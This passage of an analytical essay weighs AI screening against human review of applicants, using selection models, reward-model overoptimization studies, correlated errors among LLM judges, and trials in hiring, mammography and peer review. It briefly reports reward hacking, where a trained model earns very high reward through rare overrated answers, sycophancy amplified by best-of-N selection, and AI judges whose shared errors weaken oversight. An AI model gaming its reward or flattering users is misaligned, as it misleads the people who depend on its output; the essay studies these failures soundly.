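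Wang and Huang base that claim on computation being finite. A model that reasons in writing before it scores a file can write only so much, so a paragraph about publications leaves less room for one about an odd career path. A model also has a limited capacity to store what it learns, so training favors the patterns that raise the reward most. These limits are less restrictive than the hours in a human reader's working week. The director can pay a few more cents for a second pass devoted to unusual talent, which separates the tasks as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for two agents.

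A training signal for recognizing unusual talent is harder to get. Suppose past panels judged 1,000 applicants, including five unusual talents whom they accepted. A model that learned to reject all five could still agree with the panels 99.5% of the time, so training would do little to correct it. Counting each of the five cases twenty times would raise their share of the training signal to about 9%, but the model would still have only five examples of unusual talent to learn from.

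## Where learned scores break the model's assumptions

A model trained on only five examples of unusual talent will probably miss the sixth. Other failures would remain even if the director had a million examples. The selection model assumes that a score is the candidate's true ability plus a random error that follows the bell curve, that a second evaluator's errors are independent of the first's, and that candidates don't influence either evaluator. A *learned proxy*, a score produced by a model trained on past labels or human judgments, can violate all of these assumptions. Some violations are good reasons to have a person read more files, while others affect human readers just as badly.

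### A few very large errors

Any evaluator that passes only high scores selects for scoring errors as well as merit. Suppose that 1% of files contain something that raises their score by ten standard deviations, such as a long reference list that the AI system counts as the applicant's own publications. These applicants are otherwise like everyone else. The next table uses the director's AI system, whose score correlates at 0.57 with an applicant's value. Cut-offs and values are in standard deviations.

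| Cut-off | Flawed files among those selected | Mean value without flaws | Mean value with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.34 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 88% | 1.86 | 0.22 |

Stricter selection helps until the cut-off reaches about 1.7. A higher cut-off does harm because it removes ordinary applicants but keeps all the flawed files.

In the director's pool of 1,000, ten flawed files would take ten of the 50 places. The mean quality of her fellows would fall from 1.17 to 0.97, just above the 0.92 she would get from her own best search. If she had only ten places, flawed files would fill them all, and her fellows would be no better than average.

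She could prevent nearly all of this harm by using the AI system as a filter. If she read a shortlist of 150, she would spend ten hours on flawed files and could then disregard their scores. This would lower her net utility by only about 0.01. Large errors are therefore a reason to read the files the system selects, but not the whole pool. She can also look for large errors directly. Under the bell curve, a score more than four standard deviations above average occurs about once in 31,600 files, so even one in her pool is worth checking.

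People also make large errors, such as believing a forged reference or typing a grade into the wrong row, but they may notice when a file is strange.

### What a very high score is worth

Less extreme errors can also change what a high score means. The next table gives the expected academic strength of an applicant at several scores. Strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8, as before. The first two kinds of error have a standard deviation of 6, but the second follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than the bell curve and more large errors. In the last column, the error follows the bell curve but is ten times as large in 1% of files.

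| Score | Bell-curve errors | Laplace errors | Ten times larger in 1% of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 56.4 |
| 70 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 62.7 |
| 80 | 69.2 | 64.7 | 67.0 |
| 90 | 75.6 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| 100 | 82.0 | 65.1 | 51.0 |

The columns hardly differ for scores up to 70, where most of the data are, so an ordinary validation study would have difficulty distinguishing the three cases. But in the last column, an applicant who scores 90 is probably weaker than one who scores 60.

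*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by how quickly errors become less likely as they grow. Under the bell curve, each extra point of error lowers the likelihood by a greater proportion than the last, so a very high score is easier to explain by real strength. Under a Laplace distribution, each extra point lowers it by the same proportion, and the expected strength levels off as the score rises. With heavier tails, the proportion shrinks toward zero, so an extreme score is most easily explained by an extreme error.

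A general theorem covers this last case. Write a score as V + X, where V is the candidate's value and X is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that under slightly stronger conditions

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

Selecting on ever higher scores provably ends up no better than choosing at random if value and error are independent and large errors are sufficiently more common than large values. If the errors instead have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the mean value of the selected candidates rises without limit.

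Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers often try to limit this problem by penalizing a model in training for moving too far from its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty doesn't guarantee safety when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can then earn a very high average reward by producing a vastly overrated answer on rare occasions, even though it barely departs from its original behavior and its answers are no more useful.

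Independence is the weakest assumption here, because a learned score may err more on some kinds of candidate than on others. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and still find a case in which heavy-tailed errors make strong selection harmful.

### How learned scores hold up under strong selection

Most of the evidence comes from *reward models*, models trained on human preferences to score other AI systems' answers. In best-of-N selection, a system writes N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. This is the same problem as filling one place from N candidates.

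In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed reward model to stand in for human judgment, trained other models to imitate it, and then selected more and more strongly for high scores from the imitations. True quality, as measured by the fixed model, rose at first and eventually fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with up to 8,192 answers per question and tested how much the amount of training data matters. They trained small models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger model. The best gain in true quality grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The results hardly distinguish this formula from log M for the smallest model, but they rule out much faster growth.

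Under this formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, and another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the strength of selection only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. The director selects one applicant in 20, which is mild compared with a developer selecting one answer in 8,192, so this is less of a risk for her.

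Tests for heavy tails have mostly been reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts and found them consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Gui and colleagues used public data from 2024 to compare 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions were in computer programming, where many of the top-ranked programs were incorrect. In one of the six, choosing between two answers worked best, and choosing among 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 5.9 percentage points. In three others, any selection by score did harm.

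The input format can affect whether a reward model's choices get worse as the number of candidates grows. On a set of mathematics problems, one model showed no clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When Gui and colleagues gave it only the answer, its choices were best with four candidates and 6 points worse with 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual layout produced no clear decline, so the change of layout may partly explain the drop. A director who changes her application form should therefore test her screening system again.

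Selection among N candidates depends mainly on the top 1/N of scores. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time. If the director checks 100 random files, only about five will come from the 5% she would select, so she spends most of her effort on files that don't affect the result. She would do better to draw half her sample from the top-scoring files. Rescaling the scores, for example by taking logarithms, wouldn't help her because it leaves their order unchanged.

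Selection also amplifies smaller faults. If 10% of applicants flatter the funder but 30% of the top-scoring ones do, 30% of the fellows will be flatterers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that tell users what they want to hear. Even without heavy tails, best-of-N selection increases any bad trait that is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers.

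### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

The director might hope to remove errors by asking several AI systems and averaging their scores. This removes only the errors they don't share. If the errors of m evaluators all have the same variance and a correlation of r with one another, the variance of the average error is

(error variance) × [r + (1 − r)/m]

The share r remains however large m becomes. The next table gives the correlation between the average score and the candidate's value to the principal. It uses the running example, in which ability varies twice as much as fit, but raises the standard deviation of the score's error to 2.

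| Number of evaluators | Independent errors | Errors correlate at 0.2 | Errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Misalignment keeps the first column from reaching 1, since all the evaluators ignore fit. In the other columns, shared error lowers the limit further. Even if this error started as noise, it behaves like misalignment because adding more evaluators of the same kind can't remove it.

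Adding a different kind of evaluator can help. Suppose the director has one AI system and adds one human reader who also judges only ability and is just as noisy, but whose errors are unrelated to the system's. The correlation rises to 0.73, which is as high as she could get with an unlimited number of AI systems whose errors correlate at 0.5.

Several teams have measured how much language models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*,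 found the same trend across 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The gaps between the models' ratings and a person's ratings correlated across models at about 0.65. This figure overstates how much error the models share, because the person's errors enter every gap. If the person's ratings were as noisy as the models', models with independent errors would still show a correlation of 0.5.

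A convenient summary of such results is the *effective number* of evaluators, which is how many independent ones would average out error equally well. For n evaluators it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and their majority vote was at most slightly more accurate than the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the vote's accuracy from 72% to 69%.

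The latest models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The errors of ten weaker evaluators, built from five models with two prompts each, correlated at 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

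More independence does not always make a majority vote more accurate, however. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five weaker ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models. On a second set of questions, about safety, all the models were less accurate, and the mixed group did better than the three (71% compared with 68%).

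Using three AI systems with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors would raise the mean quality of the director's fellows from 1.17 to 1.23, while using three with independent errors would raise it to 1.34. The published figures are for right-or-wrong verdicts, so the correlation between her systems' scores could be quite different.

Human reviewers also share errors, but perhaps fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison favors people in one respect, because the annotators' majority defines the correct answer. The annotators were also not experts choosing among candidates, and reviewers from one discipline may well think more alike. Still, shared errors among AI systems strengthen the case for adding a human reader rather than paying for a fourth AI system.

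They also matter to applicants, who may face the same errors at every firm. Kim and colleagues simulated a market of 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms ranked applicants with different language models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, but when one model underrates a good applicant, other models often do too.

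### Labels that record past habits

So far, the AI system's scores have at least been meant to measure academic strength. A model trained on past panels' decisions learns to score whatever those panels rewarded, including what they rewarded out of habit.

Suppose that 20% of applicants have had unconventional careers and are as good as the rest, but past panels took one standard deviation off their marks. A model learns the panels' marks perfectly, and the director uses it to fill 50 places from 1,000 applicants. It accepts about 6% of conventional applicants and 0.5% of unconventional ones, so only one fellow has had an unconventional career, when there should be ten. Yet mean quality falls by only 3%, from 2.06 to 2.00 standard deviations above the pool average, because plenty of good conventional applicants can fill the places. The director would hardly notice the problem if she looked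 only at the quality of her fellows, and she would find no errors if she audited the model against the panels' marks.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use causal diagrams to distinguish several ways labels go wrong. In their scheme, the decision-maker cares about an outcome she can't observe, such as a patient's medical need, but the model predicts something she can observe, such as the cost of care. They cite a health program in which this substitution produced racial disparities in access to care. The panels' habit is a similar *measurement error*, because their marks are an imperfect measure of an applicant's value.

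The director could instead train the model on how fellows turned out, but she knows this only for applicants who received a fellowship, a problem called *selective labels*. Suppose 60% of applicants with strong transcripts would succeed as fellows, compared with 20% of those with weak ones. Past panels accepted applicants with strong transcripts without much thought, but accepted only the one in ten with weak transcripts who interviewed very well. Among those accepted, 60% with strong transcripts and 80% with weak ones succeeded. A model trained on these transcripts and outcomes, without the interviews, will give weak transcripts higher scores. If the director used those scores to choose from all applicants, 20% of her fellows would succeed.

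The decision can also change the outcome. A fellowship gives people time and money for research, so winners may do better partly because they won. The Dutch study of early-career grants found this effect on later funding, so a model trained to predict funding would treat a first grant as strong evidence of talent.

More data of the same kind won't fix any of this. If individual panel members also make random errors, training on many decisions averages those errors out but leaves the shared habit. The model can therefore be more accurate than any single panel member, and handing the screening back to the same people would make the results noisier without removing the habit. Biased labels are a reason to use human review only if the reviewer doesn't have the habit or sees something the records leave out, such as the interview. Otherwise the director should spend her hours on better labels,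 for example by marking a sample of old files by her own standard, including files that the panels rejected.

### Applicants who write with AI

Fish and colleagues assume that a candidate's signals are fixed, but applicants can now produce a polished proposal in seconds. A good letter used to be informative partly because writing one took effort, which able people found more worthwhile.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They measured how closely workers tailored their letters to each coding job. Before AI writing tools were common, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored letters also predicted that a worker would complete the job, but this was no longer true after the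 tools spread.

To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to the earlier data and then removed the letters from it. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without the letters, employers could compare little besides price, because workers' histories and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out.

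Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same website behaved after it introduced its own AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had used it. The tool helped weaker writers most, which made the letters more alike. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores instead, which may favor established workers over newcomers.

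Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the overall rates of hiring and job completion. This doesn't refute the simulation, because the simulation removed all the information in letters, while only 17% of the letters in their data came from the tool. But it suggests that the immediate harm was smaller than the loss of the signal alone would imply.

These letters reduce the information available to a human reader as much as they do for an AI system. Suppose AI-written proposals lower the accuracy of both the director and her AI system by a quarter, so that the correlation between her judgments and value falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the system's falls from 0.57 to 0.42. The mean quality of the system's choices also falls by a quarter, from 1.17 to 0.88. Her own net utility falls by more than a third, from 0.92 to 0.60, because she gives up as much for each hour of reading as before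 but learns less from it. AI-written applications therefore weaken the case for reading files herself.

The weakened files give the director more reason to seek evidence that is harder to fake. If an interview restored her accuracy to 0.80 but took two hours per applicant, her net utility would be 0.62, about the same as from reading the files. She would do better if the AI system drew up a shortlist from transcripts and she interviewed only the people on it. Interviews help only while applicants can't use AI to answer the questions.

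### Screeners that prefer text like their own

An AI screener may also favor applicants who use AI. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) compared résumés written by language models with equivalent ones written by people. The models consistently preferred their own versions, even after the study controlled for content quality, and the preference was stronger in larger models.

Suppose half of the director's applicants have the screening model rewrite their files, which raises their scores by half a standard deviation. These applicants are no better than the others, but they get 37 of the 50 places. Mean quality falls by only 3%, from 1.17 to 1.13, so the problem is mainly one of fairness, as with the panels' habit. If every applicant used the same model, none would gain an advantage, although their files might be less informative.

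The director could easily subtract a fixed advantage if she knew which applicants had it, but she doesn't, because current tools for detecting AI-written text are unreliable. Asking applicants whether they used AI would mostly penalize the honest ones.

Switching to another company's model may not solve the problem either. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers corrected for those models' accuracy. In one case, a judge rated a small model from its own family above a larger, more accurate model from another company. The study used academic questions rather than job applications, but applicants who write with any leading model might have some advantage with a screener built on another.

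Human reviewers have a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Manuel Bagues and Maria Perez-Villadoniga, which found that recruiters prefer candidates whose skills resemble their own. But reviewers differ in their skills, so their preferences partly cancel out across a panel, and applicants usually don't know who will read their files. A single AI screener applies the same preference to every applicant, and anyone can learn what it scores highly by testing drafts on the same model. This strengthens the case for human readers, or at least for judging applicants on facts the director has extracted from their files, not on their prose.

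### When a very high score is a bad sign

A learned score may be least accurate for weak applicants, for instance because the model was trained on few files like theirs. Suppose strong and weak applicants are equally common and each group's scores are normally distributed. Strong applicants average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and weak ones average 40 with a standard deviation of 20. Among applicants who score above 60, 76% are strong. The share drops to 25% above 70 and to less than 0.2% above 80.

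Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors are largest for candidates of below-average value, strong enough selection does worse than choosing at random. This happens even though all the errors follow the bell curve, so light tails don't prevent it. The scores from the director's AI system could correlate well with value overall and still fail in this way among the highest-scoring candidates.

Weak candidates may have a reason to make their scores more random. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) studies an agent who knows whether he is good or bad and wants a principal to keep him. He can make his result less predictable, but he can't change its average. A charity that doubts its competence might choose a risky project in a distant place, hoping for a spectacular success that attracts donors. Similarly, an applicant who doubts his chances could send the AI screener a wild proposal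 that it will score either very high or very low.

Suppose that each applicant in the example can increase the standard deviation of his score but can't reduce it below 5. If all applicants kept it at 5, the director should accept everyone who scores above 50, which would let in 98% of strong applicants and 2% of weak ones. But weak applicants would then gain by taking risks, because 31% of them would get in with a standard deviation of 20.

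Her best response is to reject very high scores as well as low ones. In equilibrium, she accepts only scores between about 51 and 71, and weak applicants choose a standard deviation of about 20. She accepts about 95% of strong applicants and 23% of weak ones. Strong applicants have no reason to take risks, because their average score is already inside the range. Espinosa and Ray prove that when the smallest possible noise is low enough, every nontrivial equilibrium has this form.

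The principal in their model sees only the result and must decide from that. Their examples are investors, voters and donors, so human judges face the problem too. The director can also read the files, which is better than rejecting her top scorers. Rejecting them would be a serious mistake if the errors were ordinary ones. Reading the ten highest-scoring files would take her ten hours and reduce net utility by 0.01 per place.

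## What happened when AI screeners replaced or joined human reviewers

So far the director has known how well each score predicts an applicant's value. A real principal has to measure this, which is hard because she normally sees how people turn out only if she accepted them (the "selective labels" problem).

### Testing an evaluator when rejected candidates disappear

Suppose a panel and an AI system each pick 50 fellows from the same 1,000 applicants, and 15 people are on both lists. If the panel's choices get the fellowships, the director never learns how the AI system's other 35 would have done. The 15 she can observe aren't a fair sample of the AI system's choices, because they also impressed the panel.

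Looking only at accepted people can also make a useful score seem useless. Suppose the director fills her places by AI score and later compares the scores with how her fellows did. Across the whole pool, the score has a correlation of 0.57 with value. Among her 50 fellows, the correlation is about 0.25 because their scores were all high and differed little. With so few people, she could easily conclude that there is no correlation.

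In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it after their own interviews. The test rating was the proxy score, the manager's judgment was the costly review, and the outcome was how long a new worker stayed. New workers stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test.

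Hoffman, Kahn and Li couldn't observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed, so they compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. Managers who overruled the test most often hired people who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if they had overruled it because their interviews had taught them something useful.

These managers resemble Frankel's biased interviewer when he is free to choose. Their firms were paying for reviews that lowered the correlation between selection and value. The firms could have gained by limiting how often managers overruled the test, although how long hires stay is only part of what an employer wants.

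### An AI system that conducts the interview

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a randomized experiment with a company that recruits customer service workers in the Philippines. They assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human interviewer, and let another 13,396 choose. Random assignment makes it possible to compare the two procedures without knowing what would have become of each rejected applicant. Applicants also took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter made every hiring decision, including those about applicants the AI had interviewed.

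The AI screener replaced an interview of 10 to 20 minutes. The proxy scores were the test results and the recruiter's rating of the interview, and the company measured success by whether people started work and stayed for a month.

| Share of all assigned applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

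The percentages include everyone assigned to each interviewer, so they show which procedure gets more lasting hires from similar applicants. The share of offers that led to lasting jobs was 56% with the AI interviewer and 53% with the human one. The AI interviewer's share should have been lower if recruiters had merely lowered their standards after AI interviews.

In the selection model, a less noisy signal could also explain the extra offers. It spreads out the recruiters' estimates, so more applicants clear any standard above the average. If all the variables are normally distributed, a 5% increase in the correlation between signal and value would produce all the extra offers with no change in the standard.

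The interview transcripts fit this explanation, since the AI system covered 6.8 topics on average and human interviewers covered 5.5. In a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) argue that differences between human interviewers add noise, and that a more consistent AI interviewer reduces it. They also find no decline in the productivity of the people hired. However, 7% of the AI system's interviews broke down for technical reasons, and another 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI.

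Lasting hires increased because more people started the job. Among those who started, 82% in both groups stayed for a month. The AI interviews may therefore have helped recruiters find people who would turn up, rather than people who would stay.

Recruiters relied less on interviews conducted by AI than on those they conducted themselves. An interview rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points after a human interview but only 4.4 points after an AI one, and recruiters shifted weight to the language test. They also took longer to decide after AI interviews. The median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days, compared with 2.6 days after a human interview, so the whole process took slightly longer even though the AI interviews happened sooner.

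Of the applicants offered a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. These applicants had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human, so a firm that offers the choice can't compare the two groups as if it had assigned them at random.

### One reader or two for a mammogram

Many of the cancers that breast screening misses are discovered later because they cause symptoms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

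The AI system's risk assessment was the proxy score and replaced most second readings. The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. The next table adds earlier results from the same trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together.

| | Two radiologists | With AI support |
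|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without known cancer who were cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings (control group = 100) | 100 | 56 |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction. It does establish that AI support wasn't worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance. The evidence that AI support finds more cancers at screening is much stronger.

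Selective labels remain a partial problem in this trial. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, counting both screening and the following two years. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so some in the control group were probably still undiagnosed after two years. If the control group had as many cancers as the AI group, its radiologists found about 63% of them at screening, not 73.8%.

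The difference could also include slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding one can harm the patient by leading to treatment she doesn't need. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, and that those deaths matter most to a screening program.

The saving in radiologists' time depends on the cut-off for a second reading, so the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* treats it as a choice by the program's operator rather than a property of the technology. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of mammograms in MASAI's AI group went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a saving of 45%, close to the 44% the trial measured.

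In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, radiologists left about two-thirds of the mammograms unread, as AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports. The program found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but it also called back about 15% more women for further tests. A program with too few radiologists might accept the extra callbacks if it had enough capacity for follow-up tests.

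### What people do with an AI system's prediction

MASAI's AI system both determined how many radiologists would read a mammogram and showed them where to look, so the trial can't separate the two effects. Other experiments have studied the second effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays and gave the AI predictions too little weight.

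*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found the same tendency in fact-checking. People overestimated their own accuracy more than they underestimated the AI system's. They also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction. The best policy was to let the AI system decide the cases where it was confident and pass the rest to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing beyond the gain from automating the confident cases.

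To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI system is confident about 70% of files and correct on 97% of those. On the other 30%, it is correct 65% of the time, while a person is correct 80% of the time.

| Who decides | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI system decides every file | 87.4% |
| The AI system decides confident cases, a person decides the rest | 91.9% |
| The same, but the person sees the prediction and is right 82% of the time | 92.5% |
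| A person sees every prediction and decides every file | 89.7% |

The last row assumes that the person overrules some correct predictions and is right on only 93% of the files where the AI system is confident. Seeing the prediction helps little on the other files because it carries little information about them. Like other deferral rules, this policy doesn't protect against misalignment.

People can also give a prediction too much weight. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research center on the digital economy, Moehring says that people ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI system's. Suppose an applicant initially has a 50% chance of being suitable, and the director and the AI system each put it at 80% after reading the same glowing reference. If she treats these as independent opinions, she will conclude that the chance is 94%, when it is still 80% because both estimates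 rest on the same reference. Moehring suggests training AI systems to focus on information that people aren't already using.

In medical trials, the effect of AI support has depended on the task. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors found growths in 55% of colonoscopy patients when an AI system flagged possible growths, compared with 40% without it. In a trial of written diagnostic cases, GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% on its own but barely helped doctors, who scored 76% with access to it and 74% without.

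Relying on an AI system may also make the principal's own reviews worse. In one study that Sánchez reviews, the rate at which doctors found growths without AI support fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using AI routinely. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, a principal who delegates for several years can't assume she will review as accurately when she resumes.

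### AI reviews of scientific papers

Human peer review is a noisy benchmark for an AI system. *PaperScorer* (2026) describes experiments at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and one would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If each committee accepts a quarter of papers, this overlap implies a correlation of about 0.53 between their scores. If the scores agree only because both reflect the papers' true merit, each committee's score has a correlation of about 0.73 with merit. That second correlation would be lower if the committees also shared habits unrelated to merit.

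Most tests of AI reviewers compare their scores with human decisions, and so treat those noisy decisions as the principal's value. The ICLR conference suits such tests because it publishes both accepted and rejected papers. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested an AI review tool on 300 ICLR papers, half of them rejected. An accepted paper had a higher AI score than a rejected one 82% of the time. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth.

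Georgantas, who developed the tool, proposes using it to flag weak papers, not to make decisions. In an ordinary pool of 1,000 papers, of which ICLR would accept about 274, the same cut-off would flag about 270, including about 12 that ICLR would accept. Rejecting all 270 unread would therefore save more than a quarter of the reviewing and lose about 4% of the accepted papers. Far more acceptances would change if a second committee repeated the process. On a subset of 100 papers, a one-paragraph prompt did almost as well as the full tool, so a conference could get most of this benefit with a simple prompt.

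Data from actual reviews are less favorable. Some ICLR reviewers submitted AI-written reviews. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) looked at 8,015 papers that had both human and AI-written reviews. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI-written reviews. The committee had seen both sets of scores, so the result partly shows which reviews it relied on. The AI-written reviews also came from whatever systems and instructions the reviewers happened to use.

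In a separate test on 60 papers, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers probably share errors or reward something that human reviewers don't. If they agreed because they all measured merit well, they should also have agreed with the human reviewers, unless people measure it very badly.

Their written comments show a similar pattern. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers and 5% for a human and an AI reviewer. Points that only AI reviewers raised were correct 82% of the time. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore helps a lot, while adding a second and third helps less.

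*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI conference added an AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers in full review. The AI system gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. In a voluntary survey, respondents called the AI reviews useful in 54% of responses and not useful in 20%. They rated the AI reviews above human ones at finding technical errors, but often complained that they were poor at assessing a paper's novelty and importance. The AI review reportedly changed the respondent's view of the paper in only 14% of responses from reviewers and committee members.

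Because every paper received an AI review, the pilot can't show whether the reviews led to better decisions. Reviews have no known right answer to check against, so Biswas and colleagues planted errors in 783 copies of published papers, which let them identify the ones their system missed. The system found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. The test didn't measure how well the system would recognize an original idea.

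A randomized test at NeurIPS (2026) compares reviewers who work alone with reviewers who can consult an AI system. Senior reviewers then assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. This can show whether experts judge reviews to be better when reviewers have AI help. The conference would need a later measure of the papers' value to find out whether AI help also improves the choice of papers.

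### Why success in medicine may not carry over

In breast screening, a biopsy can confirm whether a suspicious area is cancer, and follow-up reveals many of the cancers that radiologists missed. Women who come for screening want an accurate result and have no practical way to make a mammogram look healthier. Nobody is deliberately trying to make the AI system's score wrong, but its accuracy can still change when a hospital buys a new machine or screens different people. Sánchez cites a widely used sepsis model that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it.

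In hiring, the employer sees results only for the people it hires, and applicants can rehearse for an AI interviewer once they know what it asks. A correlation measured in the first three months may therefore overstate the correlation a year later. In peer review, the outcome of even an accepted paper is uncertain, and authors can also adapt. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without changing the science, which raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

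These differences affect where a principal should set her cut-off. A screening program can gradually relax the cut-off for a second reading and watch whether interval cancers increase. The director has no such warning if her AI system starts rejecting the wrong people. She could look up what rejected applicants achieved elsewhere, but that wouldn't show what they would have achieved with a fellowship. Still, if she often found outstanding careers among them, she would have reason to distrust the score.

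### Why cheaper AI changes little

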